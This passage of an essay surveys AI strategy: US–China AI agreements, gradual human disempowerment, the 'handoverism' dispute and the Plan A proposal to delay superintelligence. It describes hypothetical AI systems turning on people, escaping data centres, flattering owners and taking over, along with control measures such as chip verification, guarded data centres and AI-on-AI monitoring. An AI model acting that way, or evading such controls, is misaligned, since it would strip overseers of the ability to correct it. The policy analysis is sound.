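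Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have suggested making it less frightening to come second. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. A country whose missile submarines could survive a surprise attack had less reason to fire first. Similarly, a country confident that it could withstand a rival's early lead in AI would have less reason to race or to attack. This seems a sounder basis for peace than keeping everyone's data centres vulnerable, but it depends on countries being able to withstand a rival's lead in superintelligence, and nobody knows whether they could.

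### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026. A few days earlier, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American restrictions on chip exports. Trump and Xi agreed to set up the warning channel and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

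The American and Chinese governments both put their agreement to cooperate on AI in writing. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts. The wording is nearly the same, but the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese government calls it AI. An American official who talks about an agreement on superintelligence may therefore mean ordinary military software. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups, which could keep disputes from getting worse.

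The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed that AI needed "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. In public they sounded further apart. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

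The most important result may be an unwritten agreement. The day after the meeting, Bessent said on television that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Voice of America reported that this appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is "involved", and neither country could easily check what happened inside the other's command centres. A spoken agreement is better than none, because each side can complain if the other breaks it, but it would offer little protection in a crisis.

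Meanwhile, both governments are tightening control of their technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres. In October, China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft that would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and China's commerce ministry says most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

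### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Chinese leaders do not talk, at least in public, as if this were their goal, and the country is not acting with the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models can lead to superintelligence.

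However, in a memo reported in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), Trump's science adviser accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. The proposed export controls are also a modest step towards the kind of restrictions that Rendall and colleagues associate with an arms race.

China's purchases of chips can support either view. The United States allows China to buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chip under licence. Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that China has ordered few because it is developing its own chips, and that these are probably many years behind. A government desperate to have superintelligence by 2028 would presumably buy every chip it could get, but one preparing for a long contest might accept a delay to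 avoid depending on its rival.

China is clearly competing hard in AI, and wants to make money from it and use it in its military. There is only weak public evidence that it is rushing towards superintelligence regardless of the consequences. But a secret programme would leave little public evidence, and policies can change quickly. If Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, they may start a race to superintelligence, which Americans think is already under way.

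### The case for an American lead

Even if China is not racing now, Americans have good reasons to want to stay ahead. A one-party state with the first superintelligence could make its rule permanent and extend it abroad. A country that slowed down alone might gain only a few months of extra safety before its rival caught up. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

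A lead could also make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that with a healthy lead, the United States could use part of it to do more alignment work at the critical moment, and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The racing model supports his argument when capabilities are public. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 can maintain a safety level of only 20%, but one that is ahead by 0.8 can maintain 80%.

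Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States had finished, and that an American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. They add that a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it for safety work, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares much about alignment. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so that there would be time for safety, but according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

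The case for a lead therefore supports protecting models from theft and limiting exports of the best chips much more strongly than it supports removing safety rules. Both measures can keep a rival behind without making the leader's own AI more dangerous. However, chip controls also encourage China to make its own chips and may convince it that the two countries are in a race.

A country can also share some of what it learns about safety while staying ahead. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues want countries to share solutions to alignment as well. That would be a harder decision than sharing information about locks,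 because an AI that reliably obeys its owners is also more useful to their army.

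## People losing influence step by step

People could also lose control of the future gradually, without a war, a coup or any AI system disobeying anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI could replace people in one role after another, because it does each job better or more cheaply, until people have no real say in the economy, culture or the state.

### Why institutions have served people

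Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. About 60% of national income goes to workers, a share that has changed little in more than a century. So the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people, and customers have money because employers need their work. Governments also need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped bring about public schools and wider voting rights, because states wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers. Ideas have depended on people too, since creeds that ruined their followers tended to die out.

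People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, boycotting and striking. Kulveit and colleagues think these methods may matter less than the institutions' dependence on people, which is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI did the work, that dependence would end, and some of these methods would weaken too. A strike, for example, works only if the employer needs the strikers.

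The closest existing examples are "rentier states", whose governments live on income from oil or similar resources. They need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But Norway was already a democracy when it discovered a great deal of oil in 1969, and it still is. Good institutions can evidently survive a windfall, although Norway's government still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

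### One loop through the economy, the state and culture

1. Companies replace staff with AI, so wages shrink and profits grow.
2. The government used to live mainly on taxes on wages. It now taxes the profits of AI companies and pays everyone an income out of the proceeds.
3. The government has come to depend on the companies, and citizens have come to depend on the government. Ministers worry more about a data centre moving abroad than about a general strike.
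4. The companies spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising. People also get more of their news, advice and companionship from AI, and restricting it becomes less popular.
5. The law becomes friendlier to AI, and companies replace more staff.

The second step is the obvious and humane remedy for unemployment. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would make people's incomes depend on the state's goodwill just when the state had less reason to show any.

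Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages, and that neglecting schools would reduce wages by a tenth. Neglect would then cost the government $8, so spending $3 on schools to prevent it would pay for itself. If only $5 of the $100 came from taxes on wages, neglect would cost the government 50 cents, and it would keep spending the $3 only if voters or officials wanted the schools for reasons other than revenue.

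Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get even necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues say this could plausibly end in human extinction. The loop described above is far from enough to support that conclusion, because a rich society could feed everyone at a trivial cost, and people would starve only if it stopped doing so. Even relative disempowerment, though, would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

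### Why sensible people would go along

Each decision to rely on AI can be reasonable for the person who makes it. An insurer that has staff check every decision by its AI will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't. A general who insists on human judgement may lose to one who relies on faster machines. A student who expects AI to do accounting will study something else, and if firms also stop training accountants, there will eventually be nobody to take the work back. The person who decides benefits immediately, while everyone shares each small loss of human influence.

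Six years earlier, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI with human feedback, had described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning would improve people's ability to reach goals they can measure much more than their ability to reach the goals they care about. For instance, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help the voter work out what is true. Police forces might hide their failures, and investors might "own" profitable companies while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had some effect on the world. He doubted there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

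Christiano described what might happen if alignment failed. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its user asked. For example, a bank's AI could do everything the bank asks without helping the bank's former clerks.

### Would people really be so passive?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises both Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He accuses them of technological determinism, which treats technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. Both scenarios contain plenty of feedback, but all of it makes matters worse. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as an open door that people can choose whether to go through.

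Jedlička names several social processes that could change the course of events:

- People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money.
- People who lose out organise. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811–12, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. The workers at risk now are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička imagines politics splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals".
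- Early choices can be hard to undo. An act of 1846 settled the width of Britain's railway tracks, and decisions about whether to publish AI models could have equally lasting effects.
- Countries differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, and China's government has a tighter grip on companies, so a single worldwide decline is unlikely.
- Some people will grow attached to AI companions, while others will resent machines that limit their freedom. Jedlička cites a study in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't even speak.

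He concludes that the expectation of superintelligence could transform society before any superintelligence exists, which he calls a "social singularity". This could lead people to restrict or stop AI development, making the prediction of a technological singularity self-defeating.

Jedlička is convincing about the lack of opposition in these scenarios. But opponents of AI would also have to win, and the Luddites lost. Parliament made breaking textile machines a capital crime in 1812, and soldiers suppressed the movement. British workers later gained unions and the vote, and they had bargaining power because factories could not run without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take that power away. The history therefore suggests that a backlash has a better chance of succeeding while employers and armies still need people.

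Differences in how countries treat AI also offer only limited reassurance. Christiano expects states that restrain AI to fall behind those that don't, as do Kulveit and colleagues. A weaker country can still govern itself, as many small countries do today, but only if its stronger neighbours leave it alone.

Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He offers a wider range of possible futures but no method for estimating how likely each one is.

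### Aligned assistants, owners and voters

If AI systems served their users faithfully, everyone could have a tireless lawyer, lobbyist and financial adviser. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing such "AI delegates", which could keep up with a fast-moving economy on people's behalf. But a delegate that stops to consult its owner may lose a deal to one that doesn't, so owners would be under pressure to let their delegates decide. Rich people and companies could also afford more and better delegates.

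Neither difficulty is a good reason to dismiss the idea, because honest delegates would also tell people what was happening to them and help them negotiate agreements too complicated to manage alone. That could prevent the decline if people got these delegates while they still had something to bargain with. Companies would also have to sell delegates that tell customers unwelcome truths, even though flattering ones may sell better.

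Shareholders seem safer than workers because they would receive the profits of an automated economy, but most people in the United States have little ownership to fall back on, since the richest tenth of households own the great majority of shares. Even shareholders may lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

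Citizens without jobs could still use their votes to influence governments, just as pensioners do little paid work but are looked after because they vote. This is a good objection to the idea that people who are no longer economically useful would directly lose political power. However, pensioners live among working relatives, and the officials, judges and soldiers who carry out election results are people. If AI did those jobs, votes would count only as long as the AI systems and whoever directed them carried out the result.

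### A smooth transition that still ends badly

The essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes nearly everything optimists hope for except a full solution to alignment. In its scenario, superintelligent systems are fairly nice, experiments on weaker AI are informative, defences stop any system that tries to break away, and the Earth is a protected zone with something like property rights. The author still guesses that most biological humans die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years.

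The reasoning is evolutionary. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and no single authority controls them all. Some will try to acquire as many resources as possible, and these will leave more descendants than the others. As long as the solar system has plenty of unused matter and energy, the others can be generous to people and still survive. Once those resources run out, generosity becomes a disadvantage. AI generations could pass hundreds or thousands of times faster than human ones, so a friendly first generation is little evidence that AI will still be friendly thirty years later.

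Whether this takes decades depends on how fast humanity's energy use grows. The sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so energy use would have to double about 44 times to match it. That would take 44 years if it doubled every year, but about 1,500 years if it grew by 2% a year. The essay's timetable therefore requires something like the industrial explosion that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe. The essay calls 80 years very unrealistic because everything would happen sooner.

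The argument also assumes that nobody stops the competition. The author says one expansionist lineage is enough, but it would be dangerous only if all the others together could not contain it. The others could agree on a permanent safeguard, which the author accepts would solve the problem. They would have to agree early, perhaps within a year, before competition changed what the systems cared about.

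One commenter preferred to "muddle through", because nobody who saw the first industrial steam engine in 1712 could have planned for all its consequences. That is a fair warning against detailed plans, but people had generations to adapt to steam, and in the world the essay describes they would not have that long. Its author admits to great uncertainty, and its chain of assumptions is too long for a confident forecast. The essay is more persuasive as a reply to people who picture only the first few comfortable years.

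### Jobs and adoption so far

If the loop has begun, workers' share of national income should eventually fall. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues still described that share as remarkably stable, so it showed no visible sign of the loop by then. That is weak evidence about the period since, because AI has improved a great deal.

The loop could also be under way while wages are good. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the work of the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI takes over more and more tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, people could be earning more than ever shortly before their work lost its value, so falling wages would be a late warning.

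Job losses are hard to interpret too, because a company that cuts staff may be replacing them with AI or recovering from its own bad decisions. Jedlička argues that the true cause matters less than what the public blames. People who blame AI for lay-offs may organise against it even if they are mistaken.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. But the amount of work that AI does is a poor measure of its influence, since programmers could have AI write nearly all their code and still decide what to build. Adoption is a poor measure too, because a shop that only asks a chatbot to write a notice counts as using AI, just like one that has given up important decisions by letting AI set its prices and choose its suppliers.

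### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about whether humanity should ever let superintelligent AI direct its affairs, an idea that critics call "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who thought such a handover was bound to happen once superintelligence arrived. He did not prefer this outcome but feared extinction more. Teslo objects that a handover leaves no obvious place for democracy or for most people's consent.

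Two weeks later, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that many people at Anthropic held such views. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied the same day. The main positions were these:

| Who | Stated position |
|---|---|
| Some Anthropic employees, according to people familiar with internal discussions | Humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should |
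| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI should not govern and should answer to democratic processes, but giving it more freedom in particular tasks will often save lives |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | Nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | People should have agency over the future |
| Dean Ball, OpenAI | The industry wrongly treats the sidelining of people as inevitable |
| Elon Musk | People will be "like pet Labradors" beside superintelligence, though linking brains to computers might help them keep an advantage |
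| Scott Alexander, writer | If people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, it would be better to let it choose |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, writer | Handover is undesirable, but the only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence |

An Anthropic spokesperson also said that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Commentators disagree about what Amodei himself believes. He had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and had written in 2024 about a possible economy in which AI systems decide how to reward people. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, describes his reply, in which he mentioned driving, designing cancer drugs and writing software as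 tasks where AI might have more freedom. The Straits Times notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with all of Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

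The companies compete with one another, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of what they will do. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. It is also unclear how many people support a handover. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community does, but she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing her essay.

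*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) gives Ball's own views, not OpenAI's. In the lecture behind the essay, he said of the consensus that people "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not that they think it is good. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues predict, since people who dislike the direction may follow it anyway if they think everyone else will. But the quarrel also supports Jedlička, because it shows that people are plainly not drifting into this without noticing. Politicians have joined in, including Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, who argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not robots.

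Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but it will not last unless people work to maintain it. A government could keep every final decision in human hands while AI gathered the facts, drafted the options and predicted the results. If ministers had no other source of advice, their decisions would be a formality.

### Harmless delegation or lasting loss?

How much influence people keep over a decision they hand to AI depends on whether they could take it back. A state could order driverless cars off its roads tomorrow, because millions of people can still drive. But a finance ministry that had employed no human economists for fifteen years, and got most of its revenue from the companies that supplied its AI, might have the legal right to dismiss the AI and no practical way to do so.

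Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI spends without supervision, and how complicated laws have become. These figures would be useful, but most of them would also rise if people were delegating harmlessly, so they aren't enough to distinguish harmless delegation from a harmful loss of influence.

A more informative record would list the times people overruled or withdrew an AI system against the wishes of those who profited from it, what losses this caused, and whether the change lasted. Delegation looks harmless if such reversals keep succeeding and the losses stay bearable. If the losses grow every year, people are losing influence even if they are getting richer. The clearest sign that influence had been lost irreversibly would be a large and lasting majority repeatedly failing to take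 back control of a decision despite having the legal right to it.

If people never overruled an AI system, it would be hard to tell why, because nobody overrules a system whose decisions they like. Institutions could find out more by practising working without AI, as airline pilots practise flying by hand. A benefits office might run without its AI for a month each year. If it failed, it could retrain its staff while some people still knew the work. Success would show that the staff could manage without AI, but not that the companies supplying it would let a government give it up for good.

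## Delaying superintelligence

Nearly all of these failures would be easier to prevent with more time. Researchers could test their alignment methods, engineers could build defences, and governments could negotiate before they were desperate. The most detailed proposal for gaining time is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

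Plan A is a recommendation, and its only forecast is of what would follow if governments adopted it. In an 80,000 Hours interview from the same month, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo calls it the least bad plan he knows of. The group estimates a 5–20% chance that something like it happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

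### How Plan A would work

In the scenario, AI dominates the American election of 2028, and the next year the new president offers China a deal meant to end the race between states. Both governments promise to stop AI systems from improving AI at full speed. Each regulates its own companies, and other countries join later. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might accept because it is losing the race, so a tie that both sides enforce would be an improvement.

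Neither government trusts the other, so each declares where its AI chips are and lets inspectors in. Only a few companies design or make these chips, the companies' records show where most of the chips went, and a data centre that needs its own power plant is hard to hide. The two governments could find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. These checks guard against a secret race, in which a country signs the agreement but secretly keeps working towards superintelligence.

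All training of new models then stops for about six months while engineers install monitoring equipment. They also fit existing data centres with devices that prevent large training runs, so the centres can keep serving customers. Kokotajlo thinks the first equipment would cost a few billion dollars. Without it, inspectors could still check by hand that the machines were off, but customers would lose their AI services. The halt mainly protects against AI takeover, because a company might otherwise set off an intelligence explosion before anyone was ready to detect it.

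Companies resume training in new data centres and publish what they do there, including how they train each model and what values they try to give it. They keep customers' conversations private, and they keep the models' weights secret because a hidden project or a terrorist could misuse them. Publication makes a coup harder, since outsiders can look for hidden loyalties, and it lets many more scientists check for misalignment. It also weakens the commercial reason to race, because no company can keep a discovery to itself. Kokotajlo thinks publication is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. Some of his co-authors would have settled for ordinary auditing, but he fears that a company could fool a few auditors or misbehave between their visits.

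Dozens of companies around the world can now catch up with the leaders, which is another protection against a coup. The governments set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it once AIs match top human experts, and put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. The AIs may be misaligned, so companies keep them in guarded data centres with network connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies monitor them. This long pause is the plan's main defence against AI takeover, and governments can extend it if alignment remains unsolved.

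Life would still change quickly during the pause. In the scenario, the American economy grows by more than 80% a year, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and the government pays every citizen a dividend. The dividend prevents poverty but makes people's incomes depend on the state, as in the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Plan A protects less against gradual disempowerment than against a sudden takeover.

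The remaining step prepares for the agreement collapsing. By 2033 both countries would have far more computing power than in 2029, and might make as much progress in a month as they once would have in a year. To prevent this faster race, each government gets the means to destroy the other's new data centres. The chips could stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada. If the rival sent troops to seize them, the owners would presumably destroy the chips first. This arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles MAIM, except that the governments set it up by agreement and away from their own cities, to reduce the chance that an attack on a data centre starts a world war.

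The group has run about a hundred tabletop exercises. About ten began with the United States and China already wanting such a deal. These went better on average, but some still ended in disaster. In about two of them, governments limited computing power without opening up the research. Researchers made little progress on alignment, a new American administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Role-playing can show how a delay could be wasted, but it can't establish how likely that is.

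### The plans it competes with

The scenario gives the president four alternatives:

| Plan | What the United States does | The AI Futures Project's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| D ("do nothing") | Lets its companies race through the intelligence explosion to beat China | It leaves no time to solve alignment |
| C ("burn the lead") | Adds safety rules, but only ones that cost no more than its lead of a few months | A few months are probably too short |
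| B | Does the same, and sabotages Chinese AI to keep its lead | It brings conflict with China and still leaves too little time |
| S ("shut it all down") | Agrees with other countries to stop creating new AI, while existing models stay in use | The agreement could well collapse within about a decade |

Plans B, C and D can all begin with negotiations. In the group's short scenarios, the negotiations fail because the United States refuses to let China check whether the US is complying.

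Plan S is the serious alternative to Plan A. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 quotes a test for choosing between them. It recommends Plan S to people who think an agreement would last and that more capable AI would do little for safety research, and Plan A to people who think the agreement is fragile and that such AI would be both safe and helpful. History gives some support to pessimism about treaties. The main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but the last of them expired in 2026, and the United States left its nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years.

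The two plans are more alike than you might expect from their names. The preferred version of Plan S also ends after several years, once people have agreed on a safe way to continue. They differ mainly on whether AI should become more capable in the meantime.

### Objections to Plan A

Plan A needs an unusually wise government. Alexander says its premise is that America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would. One reader of the *AI 2040* announcement asked why a president who thought the AI companies were too powerful wouldn't just take them over. *AI 2040* predicts that the leading companies will oppose the deal, but hardlyworking1 notes that it doesn't discuss how anyone would overcome their opposition. China might also reject an agreement that preserves America's lead in computing power.

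Kokotajlo replies that people in Washington know what is politically possible today but are bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord similarly expects an agreement to become more plausible as people see what existing systems can do. Both are good reasons to have a plan ready. But in many of the group's exercises, leaders suddenly tried to shut everything down after an incident such as an AI escaping from its data centre, and by then it was usually too late.

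Publishing research also helps cheats and thieves, because a secret project could copy every improvement. Nobody could take the knowledge back if the deal failed. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated the American companies, so he thinks publication would give away little. The plan relies on secret projects having too few chips to use what they learn.

How well the deal protects against a secret project depends on how much a shortage of computing power would slow it, which is uncertain. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of questions for further research, gives the group's best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The group expects a secret project to have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. If every tenfold cut has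 the same effect, a transition that would have taken those companies one year would take the secret project about fourteen. At the lower end of the interval, it would take about six, less than the planned delay. The group estimates a 10% chance that a secret project matches top experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens by then, so cheating may be the smaller worry.

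Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should be terrified of the present situation, because in that case the big companies could do it in months. He is right, and this is a reason to restrict the big companies, but it doesn't make the hidden project any less dangerous.

Monitoring equipment can show what a company did, but people still have to decide whether it was safe. Suppose a Chinese company developed AI that learned continually on the job, which made it much more useful, but existing alignment methods didn't work on it. The Chinese regulator might approve it, the American government might object, and neither would have proof. Kokotajlo considers mistaken approval of a dangerous system the most likely way for Plan A to fail once it has begun. He hopes that rival companies and independent scientists, who could see the research,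 would argue against such an approval like opposing lawyers in court. He says that people who are really afraid of such mistakes should choose Plan S.

The threat to destroy computers is weaker than it looks. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, points out that a government that destroys its rival's data centres can expect to lose its own. The loss would do more damage each year as the economy came to depend on data centres. Kokotajlo wants the damage to be high, so that no government attacks over a dispute about tariffs. But he told 80,000 Hours that if American companies said they had solved alignment, and other countries thought this was probably true, those countries might not dare to stop them. The threat should therefore deter a blatant bid for world domination better than it deters a reckless AI project that other countries think is probably safe.

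Davidson also worries that the new computers would be "dry tinder". *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes his argument that the plan could make things much worse if AI would not otherwise have improved itself explosively. A shortage of computing power might have kept progress slow, and the plan would remove that shortage. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects progress to stall. The review replies that the danger depends on how much researchers know about alignment when an explosion begins, and that they would know more after several years of Plan A.

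Davidson would rather limit the number of computers and let the algorithms improve, because building new data centres would take time if the agreement broke down. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but defends his own version, partly because governments can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy computers. He also argues that new kinds of AI are more likely to defeat alignment methods than extra copies of the old kind, and that a safe design might need ten times as much computing power as an unsafe one. Larsen concedes that a limit on computing power would be easier to enforce. The choice depends largely on whether governments would really destroy the computers, and there is good reason to doubt that they would.

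People who doubt that AI will soon automate research can support some measures before that question is settled. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes measures that would cost little even if AI never automates research, including work on technology for verifying agreements. Having that technology ready would make any international pause cheaper and quicker to start.

Other critics think 2040 is much too soon. In the scenario, governments give AI the final say over things like nuclear weapons once researchers are very confident that it is aligned, while people keep control of everyday policy. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one critic calls a handover in barely over a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and wants Plan S instead. The plan allows a later date because the pause can continue until alignment is solved, but this would not satisfy someone who thinks people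 should never give up that authority.

### What the wait could cost

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If an aligned superintelligence could have prevented nearly all of these deaths from the start, the ten-year delay in Plan A would result in about 620 million avoidable deaths. The true figure would be lower, because even a perfect drug has to be tested, manufactured and delivered, but it could still be enormous.

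Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. If the only choice is between now and never, building it now raises life expectancy when

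(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. This result concerns average lifespan, and few people would think it sensible to accept a 97% chance of death for a 3% chance of living for centuries. Bostrom's later models allow for people's dislike of such gambles.

The more realistic choice is between sooner and later:

expected years = years lived during the wait + chance of surviving the wait × (1 − risk at launch) × 1,400

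Kokotajlo thinks that AI would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions, so this example uses 50% as the risk of an immediate launch. It uses his 15% as the risk after the ten-year delay in Plan A, and treats both figures as the chance that everyone dies.

- Launching at once gives 0.5 × 1,400, or 700 years.
- In Bostrom's model one person in forty dies each year, so about 78% survive a ten-year wait, and people live 8.8 years of it on average. Waiting therefore gives 8.8 + 0.779 × 0.85 × 1,400, or about 936 years.

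Waiting is clearly better on these numbers. If the immediate risk were below about 33%, launching at once would be better.

That threshold is too high because the model overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. One death a year for every forty people would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The world's population is fairly young, and most people now alive will die decades from now. At the actual death rate, about 92% would survive the ten years, and the threshold would fall to about 21%. Someone who puts the immediate risk at 25% should prefer to wait if waiting would reduce it to 15%.

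In most of Bostrom's calculations, the best delay is between zero and a few years. It is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate speed, because the risk soon becomes small if research is very fast, and waiting does little to reduce it if research is very slow. Caring less about the distant future usually favours a longer delay, while giving priority to the worst-off favours a shorter one, because the old and the sick have less time left.

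Bostrom advises reaching human-level AI quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest just after that point, when researchers can study the system they need to make safe. Plan A calls for slowing down earlier and pausing for longer. The disagreement is partly about medicine. Alexander expects human-level AI to cure many diseases during the pause. If it did, fewer people would die while waiting, and the best delay under Bostrom's own model would be longer. Bostrom doubts that deaths would fall so quickly, since new treatments have to go through long trials.

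The analysis also leaves out future generations, as Bostrom says plainly. In his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that other important factors would affect the best date. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a critic expected people to quote it in favour of speeding up and forget its qualifications. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Leaving out future generations matters a great deal because extinction would prevent them from existing, whereas a ten-year delay would do them little harm. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, when future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

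### Bans without an end

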